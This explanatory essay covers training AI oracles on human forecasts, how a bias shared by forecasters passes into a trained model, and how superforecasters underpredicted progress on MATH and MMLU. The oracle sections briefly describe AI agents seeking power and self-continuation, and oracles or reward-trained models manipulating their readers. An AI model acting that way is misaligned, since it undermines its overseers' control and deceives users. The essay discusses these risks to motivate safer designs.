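# Superforecasters' underprediction of AI progress and the bias of human forecasts as training labels

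## Why a question-answering AI might be trained on human forecasts

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems that only answer questions, including questions about the dangers of AI. Such a system learns from examples that come with answers, but nobody has the answers to questions about the year 2100. A developer could instead train it on people's forecasts about 2100. The system would then learn what the forecasters knew, and possibly also their mistakes. For example, superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions less than a year ahead, but in several forecasting exercises of the early 2020s they expected less AI progress than occurred in the following years.

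### Oracles and agents

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an early analysis of the idea, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would not be harmless.

The alternative that worries people is an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may pursue both even if nobody asked it to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that current training could produce such goals by accident. Language models first learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it. They are then rewarded for answers that people like, which can teach them to steer their readers. The core of their proposed system, the Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates how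 probable a statement is. The predictor is never rewarded in training for what happens after someone reads its estimate. An earlier description of the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), limited the system's "actions" to computing probabilities for answers.

In a 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin compared the idea to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains. He also asked whether the design was more compatible with agency than people had realized. Bengio said it was, and that people had missed this partly because of how he had presented it.

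*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, concedes that the safety argument does not cover honest mistakes. A predictor without goals could work as designed and still wrongly report that some danger is negligible, because its training data pointed that way.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an older design, the "counterfactual oracle", which addresses the worry that an oracle seeking reward might use its answers to manipulate the people reading them. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance that nobody sees the answer. In that case, an automated system stores it, waits to see whether the event happens, and then rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. The training data therefore has to come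 from the cases where the answer had no reader to influence.

In his 2019 post *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong told entrants that the oracle must get its reward by the end of each run, so someone has to estimate the outcome at that point. The estimate is a formality for a question about next week's share prices, but it is the only basis for the reward when the question is about 2100.

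### Where outcome labels run out

A label is the target that a model learns to reproduce for a given input. An outcome label is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. It becomes available when the question resolves, which happens when the stated criteria settle the answer. Some questions about AI risk resolve quickly and others take generations.

| When it resolves | Example | When an outcome label exists |
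|---|---|---|
| Next month | Will an AI developer report in January 2027 that one of its models evaded a safety monitor? | Within weeks |
| In ten years | Will an accident caused by an AI system kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2036? | By the start of 2037 |
| In 2100 | Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100? | In most cases, after everyone now working on AI has retired |
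| Never | Would a disaster have followed if a developer had released a model that it withheld? | At no time |

The question about 2100 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar wrote up the AI-risk forecasts with the institute and also reports forecasts of extinction, which the organizers defined as a human population below 5,000.

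Questions that resolve within weeks can supply thousands of labels, but each one matters little. A ten-year question resolves after developers have replaced the model that needed the label. For questions about human extinction, the only label anyone could realistically train on is 0, because extinction would leave nobody to do the training. And some useful questions never resolve because nobody runs the experiment. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tests the treatment in the cases where people do not see its answer. Similarly, a question about whether a safety measure works never resolves if no developer tries the measure.

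Past events have limits as training data for forecasting. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model has often read how past events turned out, so it can recall the answer instead of forecasting it. Comparable events may also be sparse. They give the example of the US presidential election, which happens once every four years and in a different context each time. If AI that outperforms people at most work arrives, there will be no earlier instance to learn from.

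### Forecasts as proxy labels

A proxy label stands in for an outcome that nobody yet knows. Here the proxy is a human forecast, and its most obvious advantage is that it is available now, since a panel of forecasters can give a numerical estimate for the 2100 question today.

A human forecast is also a probability, which can make it a better training target than the outcome, even for questions that have resolved. Lee and colleagues discuss a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. By their account, SpaceX succeeded in March, so the outcome label is 1. Nobody could have known that in December, and a model that learns to answer "100%" to such questions has probably learned to be overconfident.

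They formalize the point with a small model. Suppose a preliminary test takes place in February and succeeds with probability π. The flight then succeeds with probability β after a good test and α after a bad one. The probability that a perfect forecaster would have given in December, which they call the hidden probability, is

$$P_{hidden} = (1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi\,\beta$$

Suppose, for illustration, that π = 0.7, α = 0.2 and β = 0.9. The hidden probability is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. The outcome label of 1 is off by 0.31, and if the flight had failed, the label of 0 would have been off by 0.69. If the label were instead a 60% forecast from a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen, it would be off by only 0.09.

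Lee and colleagues prefer to train on market forecasts when there are few similar questions, and on outcomes when there are many, because the ones and zeros then average out close to the hidden probability. They expect a model trained only on market forecasts to struggle to beat the market, so they recommend using both forecasts and outcomes where both exist. For questions still open, they suggest using a later market forecast as the label, when some of the uncertainty has gone.

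All this assumes that the market's error is noise, which varies from one forecaster to the next and shrinks with averaging. But forecasters can also share an error, and averaging does not reduce it.

Developers could build an oracle without training it to copy human forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true". Such a system would treat a forecast as a claim with a source and a date. It would have to explain why the forecaster made the claim, but would not have to treat it as true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the component that separates claims from facts must do, but have not supplied a finished algorithm for it.

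### How good the best forecasters are

The case for human labels depends on how well people forecast, and the standard measure of that is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines the score for a single forecast as $(p-o)^2$, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, which makes 0.25 a natural baseline.

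Calibration is a separate measure of forecast quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, her 80% forecasts will have an average Brier score of 0.16 rather than 0, because one in five of those events won't happen.

Crowds usually forecast better than their individual members. A crowd's forecasts are often combined by taking the median, or middle value. If five people say 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10%, while the 60% forecast pulls the mean up to 19.4%. Individual errors partly cancel in a median, and Lee and colleagues expect it to perform much better than the typical person in the crowd. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares people and language models on the same forecasting questions, the general public's median forecast had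 a Brier score of 0.096 and the superforecasters' had a score of 0.076. Lee and colleagues quote 0.121 and 0.096 for the same groups, a similar gap.

The superforecasters got their name in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes it in detail. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the top 2% together in teams.

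About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so their success was not just luck. Teams of them beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, and superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The data behind such findings are large by the standards of psychology. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, drew on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the project's advantage to training against cognitive biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and markets, better methods of combining forecasts, and the elite teams themselves.

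This record is strong, but it covers a narrow range of questions. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organizers picked questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A few hundred such questions cannot show whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and forecasts of AI catastrophe often fall in that range. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock saw no evidence that political or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years out. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute similarly caution, about their own tournament, that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI or to the distant future.

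### Checking forecasters on AI

Forecasts about the distant future can't be checked yet, but some questions about AI resolve within a few years. Many of these are about the score the best system will reach by a certain date on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Forecasters have faced such questions about three benchmarks.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. In one problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). Language models at the time solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems.

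MMLU is a test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One law question is whether a salesman who ignored a warning sign can recover damages after an explosive charge in the driveway injured him. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% and estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%.

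*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One question, reprinted in *L-Eval* (2023), is about why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man named Tate. *QuALITY* reported scores of 55.4% for its baseline models and 93.5% for people.

Scores on tests like these make it possible to grade forecasters on AI separately, which matters because a good overall record can hide poor forecasts about AI. For example, a forecaster might answer "10%" to 200 questions, 180 about politics and 20 about AI. If 12 of the political events and 8 of the AI events happen, that is exactly 10% of the total, so her calibration looks perfect. Her Brier score is 0.09, in the same range as the crowds in *ForecastBench*. But the AI events happened 40% of the time, and on those questions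 alone her score is 0.33, worse than if she had answered 50% to each.

The numbers are invented, but superforecasters' low probabilities for AI results in the XPT suggest that the pattern is real. A developer choosing a source of labels by overall accuracy could reasonably pick this forecaster. An oracle trained on her forecasts would then learn about AI risk from the 20 questions she got most wrong.

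## How an error shared by forecasters passes into a trained model

A model trained on human forecasts learns to reproduce their average, including any error the forecasters share. Nothing in the labels marks it as an error. Simple algebra shows how much harm a shared error does and when a developer would do better to train on outcomes.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast *f* is the sum of three parts:

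$$f = p + b + e$$

Here *p* is the true chance of the event, the probability that a perfect forecaster would have given at the time. Lee and colleagues call this the "hidden probability". The error *b* is the same for every forecaster and is negative if they all put the chance too low. The noise *e* differs between forecasters and averages zero.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between bias and noise with coins. Forecasters have to predict whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, a 0.25 chance. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, as will everyone else with that belief. This error is a bias. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two. She answers 0.5 if it was heads and 0 if it was tails. Her answers are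 right on average, so her error is noise. Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise "difficult, arguably impossible" for a single event, but the two produce different patterns over many events.

Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of reaching some benchmark score by a given date, and forecasters put the chance at 10% on average. Then *p* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.5. Suppose individual forecasts typically differ from that average by 0.2. Averaging 100 independent forecasts divides this noise by the square root of 100, leaving 0.02, so the crowd's answer will almost certainly be close to 0.1. Recruiting another thousand forecasters would reduce the noise further but leave the bias at −0.5.

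### What training converges on

Let *q* be the model's answer. Training on squared error means choosing *q* to make the average of (*q* − *f*)² as small as possible. Since the noise averages zero, that average is

$$E[(q-f)^2] = (q-(p+b))^2 + \sigma^2$$

where σ is the typical size of the noise. The model can't do anything about σ², so its best answer is *q* = *p* + *b*. In the example it learns to answer 10%.

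The Brier score compares the answer with the outcome *o* instead:

$$E[(q-o)^2] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster faces. Substituting *q* = *p* + *b* gives *b*² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the shared error adds *b*² to the expected score. In the example, the expected score is 0.24 for a perfect forecaster and 0.49 for the trained model, which is far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

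A shared error adds its square to the Brier score, so small errors matter much less than large ones. An error of −0.1 adds 0.01, well below the gap of 0.02 to 0.025 between the scores of the public's median forecast and the superforecasters' in *ForecastBench*. An error of −0.5 adds 0.25, at least ten times that gap. A developer who tested the model against new forecasts from the same panel would not notice either error, because the model would match the panel almost perfectly.

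So far *b* has been a fixed number, but in practice it varies from question to question. A model learns the average forecast for similar questions. If forecasters are all too low on some AI questions and all too high on others, with no pattern, those errors can cancel across questions much as noise cancels across people, provided the model doesn't memorize each label. Underprediction across the whole subject does not cancel, so how regular the error is matters as much as how large it is.

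### Better crowds and the shared error

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, compared several ways of combining forecasts on data from the Good Judgment Project. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so bias here means a tendency to expect too much or too little change. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of information scattered among forecasters. This is a reason to prefer a market price to a simple average as a training label, although the questions were geopolitical and stayed open for at most 180 days.

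Choosing better forecasters to supply training labels helps less than one might expect. In their 2021 paper, Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction was the main reason the Good Judgment Project's three methods worked: training people, putting them in teams, and identifying the most talented. A model trained on many ordinary forecasts would get much of the superforecasters' advantage anyway, because training averages out the noise.

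A developer also can't find the shared error *b* by studying the forecasts. If everyone on a panel answers about 10%, the true chance could be 10% with no shared error, or 60% with a shared error of −50 percentage points. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this point for any set of "weak supervisors", its term for imperfect sources of labels. Adding some amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. A developer can therefore learn how the supervisors' errors differ by comparing their labels, but not what error they share. A panel that agrees closely may have little noise but a large bias.

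### When outcomes make better labels

The shared error can be detected only by checking forecasts against outcomes, but a single outcome is a crude label. Lee and colleagues studied this tradeoff with their model of a spacecraft launch. They compared the December market forecast, the market forecast after the February test, and the outcome as labels. For each, they simulated *N* similar events, averaged the labels, and measured how far the average was from the hidden probability.

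The simulation that Lee and colleagues describe in an appendix includes a shared error. It gives each of the three underlying probabilities two error terms. "Biased noise" is the collective error that expert forecasters make even in the best conditions, and "unbiased noise" depends on which forecasters happened to take part. The December forecast had the lowest variance and the highest bias, while the outcome had the highest variance and the lowest bias. As the market's bias grew, outcomes became the better label at a smaller *N*.

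The forecast made after the test fell between the other two, though it was sometimes the best of the three. Whether it helps depends on where the forecasters went wrong. In the earlier example, the test succeeds with probability 0.7, and the flight succeeds with probability 0.9 after a good test and 0.2 after a bad one, so the hidden probability of a successful flight is 0.69.

- If forecasters think the test has only a 0.3 chance, their December forecast is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. By March they have seen the test result, and their later forecasts average the correct 0.69.
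- If they are right about the test but think a good one gives the flight only a 0.5 chance, their December forecast is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 again. This time their later forecasts also average 0.41.

Once AI reaches a milestone, forecasters can correct their errors about when that would happen, but reaching it doesn't help them correct errors about what it would lead to.

A simpler calculation shows how many outcomes it takes to beat the forecasts. Suppose that *N* questions with the same true chance have resolved independently, and that there is one forecast for each. The average outcome has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, and the average forecast has one of *b*² + σ²/*N*. Outcomes are the better label when

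$$N > \frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, the numerator is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. The crossing point is 20 questions for a shared error of −0.1 and 0.8 questions for one of −0.5.

| Resolved questions | Error of outcomes | Error of forecasts, b = 0 | Error of forecasts, b = −0.1 | Error of forecasts, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.258 |
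| 20 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.252 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

If forecasters are off by 50 percentage points, a single yes-or-no outcome is a better label than their forecast. Larger crowds barely change this comparison. If each label were the average of 100 forecasts, the crossing point for an error of −0.1 would move from 20 questions to 24.

In this simple setting, shared error is the only reason to prefer outcomes to forecasts as training labels when there are many similar questions. Without it, forecasts are at least as good however many questions there are, because an unbiased forecast between 0 and 1 can't vary more than the outcome, which is always 0 or 1.

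The calculation overstates the accuracy of outcomes because it treats AI questions as independent, and they often aren't. One unexpectedly capable model can settle a dozen benchmark questions the same way. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the expected squared error of their average can't fall below 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, however many questions resolve. Forecasts with a shared error of −0.1 have a squared error of only 0.01, so outcomes would never become more accurate than those forecasts. Outcomes would still be more accurate than forecasts that are off by −0.5, even after one question. A few surprising years in AI are therefore good evidence of a large shared error but poor evidence of a small one.

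### Mixing outcomes and forecasts

Using both labels, as Lee and colleagues recommend, shrinks the shared error without removing it. If a developer gives the outcome a weight *w* and the forecast a weight 1 − *w*, the model converges on

$$w\,p + (1-w)(p+b) = p + (1-w)\,b$$

An equal mixture halves the shared error and cuts the resulting excess Brier score to a quarter. In the running example, the model's forecast rises from 10% to 35%, and the excess score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625.

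The best weight to put on outcomes depends on how many questions have resolved. For a shared error of −0.5, it is about 55% with one resolved question and about 95% with 20. But choosing the weight requires a rough estimate of *b*, which has to come from resolved questions.

Some ways of mixing human forecasts with outcomes correct the forecasters' shared error much less than others. Lee and colleagues describe a rule from Halawi and colleagues (2024) that counts a model's answer as correct if it lies within 15 percentage points of the market forecast, on the side of the actual outcome. If the market forecast is 60% and the event happens, any answer from 60% to 75% is correct. This seems sensible if the market is roughly right. But if the market forecast is 10% and the true chance is 60%, the rule never accepts an answer above 25%.

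Mixing outcomes with forecasts does not correct the error on a kind of question that has never resolved, because *w* is zero there and the model still converges on *p* + *b*. Outcomes on other subjects don't help by themselves, because the model can easily distinguish the subjects. If it trains on outcomes for elections and forecasts for AI catastrophes, it can learn the true chances for the first and the forecasters' error for the second. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes a similar setting, which combines data from a related source with imperfect labels for the target task. Both the data and the labels are biased, so mixing them generally cannot make an estimate converge on the truth as the data grow. Outcomes from short-range AI questions could correct forecasts about 2100 only if forecasters make a similar error on both.

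### Scoring against a proxy

Economists and computer scientists have met the same problem when paying forecasters. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, wanted to score people immediately on questions like whether humans will have traveled to Mars by 2030. Their method scores a forecast *y* against a stand-in for the truth, $\hat\theta$:

$$R = 1 - (y-\hat\theta)^2$$

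A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets her highest expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Witkowski and colleagues proved that their rule has this property if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true chance. The proxy can be noisy, and it never has to equal the true chance exactly.

Forecasters scored against a biased proxy do better by repeating its bias. If the true chance is 0.6 and the proxy averages 0.1, a forecaster who correctly reports 0.6 scores 0.25 less on average than one who reports 0.1. A model trained on squared error against the proxy incurs the same average penalty, *b*², for predicting the true chance.

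Witkowski and colleagues used the crowd's own average forecast as their proxy, after "extremizing" it, or moving it further from 50%. They did this because forecasters often hold separate pieces of evidence. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. If two people each toss it once in private and get heads, each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 68%, but someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%. Extremizing recovers some of this lost confidence, but it also magnifies a shared error that has put the crowd on the wrong side of 50%. With the setting they used, a crowd average of 10% becomes 1.2%, which is a worse label if the true chance is 60%.

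Witkowski and colleagues tested the proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project by trying to identify the better of two forecasters. With up to four questions, scoring against the proxy worked slightly better than scoring against outcomes. With more questions, scoring against outcomes worked better. At 30 questions, scoring against outcomes identified the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time, while scoring against the proxy did so 73% of the time and appeared to be leveling off. They took this as a sign that the proxy had some bias. The bias was probably small, because these were geopolitical questions lasting less than a year, and crowds forecast those well.

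*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes "surrogate" scoring rules, which adjust scores for a faulty proxy using the rates at which it wrongly indicates yes or no. These rules work if those rates are known or can be estimated well, but a panel's forecasts alone do not reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

### Whether a strong model can outgrow its labels

The algebra assumes that the model learns to reproduce its labels. A capable model might not do so if its earlier training already gave it more information about AI than the forecasters had. The labels might then teach it only what kind of answer to give, and it would use that information to produce better numbers.

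There is experimental support for this. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, trained small language models on correct answers and had them label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. To measure the result, they calculated the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

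The "student" is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the "ceiling" is the same large model trained on correct answers. A student that only copies its supervisor scores 0. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%.

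Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which gives some support to the idea that a strong model will become more accurate than its labels. But the mistakes in these experiments came from small models and may have been hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of mistakes. In one experiment, they built supervisors that used only some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The student was barely more accurate than these supervisors. When they replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

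A more extreme test added a sentence to each prompt stating the supervisor's answer, which made the answer trivial to copy. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Burns and colleagues warned that real human errors might be closer to the kind that are easy for a model to imitate. Future models will probably represent human thinking in detail, so they could imitate human judgment more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small language model. This seems especially likely for forecasts, since a language model's training data may include thousands of them along with the reasoning behind them.

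In newer theoretical work, Li and Cai show that a student model inherits the parts of its supervisors' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because it can represent the supervisors' largest mistake only in the second. Their proofs cover linear models trained on squared error, and their experiments use synthetic data, so the exact results may not carry over to large language models. But to represent an error like "forecasts about AI are 50 points too low," a model only has to recognize that a question is about AI.

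Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that have learned a misleading pattern. A standard example is an image classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts, and so relies partly on the background. In their model, a student given enough of its supervisor's labels always beats the supervisor if unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited labels. Superforecasters who built their record on politics and then label questions about AI may be in a similar position, though the theorem is about regression models, not people.

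Liu and colleagues improved their student models by retraining them on the examples the students were most confident about. This method is harder to justify for forecasts, where confidence means a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that had learned the forecasters' error would be most confident about some of the events whose probability it most underestimated. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasizes the supervisor instead. The paper's bounds on the student's errors depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and on stopping training before the student overfits to the labels.

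None of these experiments trained a model on forecasts of AI progress, so a strong model might still do better than the algebra predicts. Whether it does depends on the pattern of the forecasters' errors. If their forecasts were too low on nearly every AI question, the model would have a simple rule to copy. Forecasts that were too low on some benchmarks and too high on others for no obvious reason would be harder to imitate, and more of the error could average out.

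## The forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores commissioned in 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH and MMLU, paid for forecasts of how quickly AI would improve on them. His group used Hypermind, a platform where forecasters win prize money for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasts also covered two vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize what happens in a video, and a version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can still classify images after someone has altered them to fool it.

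At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt himself expected slower progress. He noted that the trend implied about 80% by 2028, which he found hard to believe.

### Minerva and the first results

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

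| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they had thought 90% likely to contain the result. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%. It wrote out its reasoning step by step and gave the answer it reached most often over many attempts.

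Google published this result on June 30, the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The forecasts for later years would still have looked just as bad, because Minerva had almost reached the score that forecasters expected for 2025.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected even less progress than the crowd did. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he reported that he and the crowd both missed very badly on two questions. He still finished 70th out of 146, slightly above average, which suggests that most participants made similar mistakes.

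Hardly any AI researchers had registered forecasts, so it is unclear whether they would have done better. Based on informal conversations, Steinhardt suspected that they would have done worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites his experiment as showing that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, but the evidence about experts from that first year is only anecdotal.

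### Steinhardt's own forecasts

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour making their own forecasts for the next round, the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. He published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

The MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that pace would have brought it to 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump. Steinhardt guessed that the record would rise about 60% as fast as before, which gave a forecast of 71%.

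He also estimated the chance of no progress at all. Six papers since the start of 2019 had introduced language models that set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is

$$e^{-1.7} \approx 0.18$$

For papers specifically about mathematics, he assumed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance that none would appear in a given year. Multiplying the two chances gives 6%. He settled on about 12%, partly because a slow year for one kind of paper would probably be slow for the other, and partly because developers might not test their new models on MATH.

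For MMLU, he started from models that already existed. Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A model that combined their strengths would gain

$$(75 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 6.7 \text{ points}$$

and score 74.2%. A further year of somewhat slower progress would add 10.8 points, for a total of 85%. Steinhardt leaned toward a median of 83%, then lowered it a little in case no major new model appeared.

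The scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so his median forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, checked whether his reasons had been right as well, since two good forecasts could be luck. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics. He guessed that about 8 points of the gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 from its larger size, 4 from a better balance between size and data, and 2 from more data. Having less specialized mathematical training than Minerva had probably lowered its score by a point.

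Steinhardt anticipated most of these sources of improvement, but he forgot that newer models would train on more data and that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respects. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, though he probably underestimated how large the gain would be.

### Two crowds, one question

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked its own users the same questions. Its question *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* used Hypermind's rules so that both versions would resolve identically. The July 2022 medians are therefore directly comparable.

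| Benchmark | Hypermind | Metaculus | Score in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | about 83% | 86.4% |

Metaculus was 4.4 points too high on MATH and about 3.4 too low on MMLU. Hypermind was too low on both, by 5.5 and 13.9 points, and the MMLU score was again far outside its forecasters' range, even though they could update their forecasts until mid-August. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done slightly better than Metaculus on MATH because its distribution was narrower and still included the result.

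The gap between the crowds matters more to a developer who needs labels than either crowd's score. Suppose a developer in July 2022 had wanted a label for the question "Will an AI system score above 80% on MMLU by June 2023?" Hypermind's median forecast was below 80% and Metaculus' was above it, so Hypermind's crowd gave this less than a 50% chance and Metaculus' gave it more. The forecasters in each crowd shared an error, so the developer's choice of crowd would have determined which error the model was trained on.

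It would have been hard to know in advance which crowd to trust. Hypermind's poor result in 2022 gave reason to doubt its forecasters, but Metaculus forecasters had not been tested in the same way. In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned AI questions that ran on both platforms, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed only the Metaculus forecasts.

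Metaculus has a broader record on AI. In an analysis for Metaculus, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred examined 88 resolved questions that asked for a number or a date. They scored each forecast by treating it as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (such as whether the answer would be below 10, or below 20) and averaging the Brier scores, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for treating every possible answer as equally likely. On 64 yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The crowd did better than uninformed guessing on both sets, but these averages do not measure whether it tended to expect too much progress or too little.

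Metaculus' forecasters may also have benefited from Hypermind's mistake. They could read in the MMLU question that the 2022 score had been well outside the earlier forecasters' intervals. At least one participant in the XPT cited the MATH result as a reason not to underestimate progress again. Hypermind's forecasters could see the same results, but their MMLU forecast was still much too low.

### Why Hypermind's forecasts were low

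One explanation is that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Suppose someone's MMLU forecast for 2022 was a bell curve centered on 57.1%. The chance of a score of 67.5% or more would be about 2% with a standard deviation of 5 points, but about 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The limit could therefore have made a reasonable forecast look very bad.

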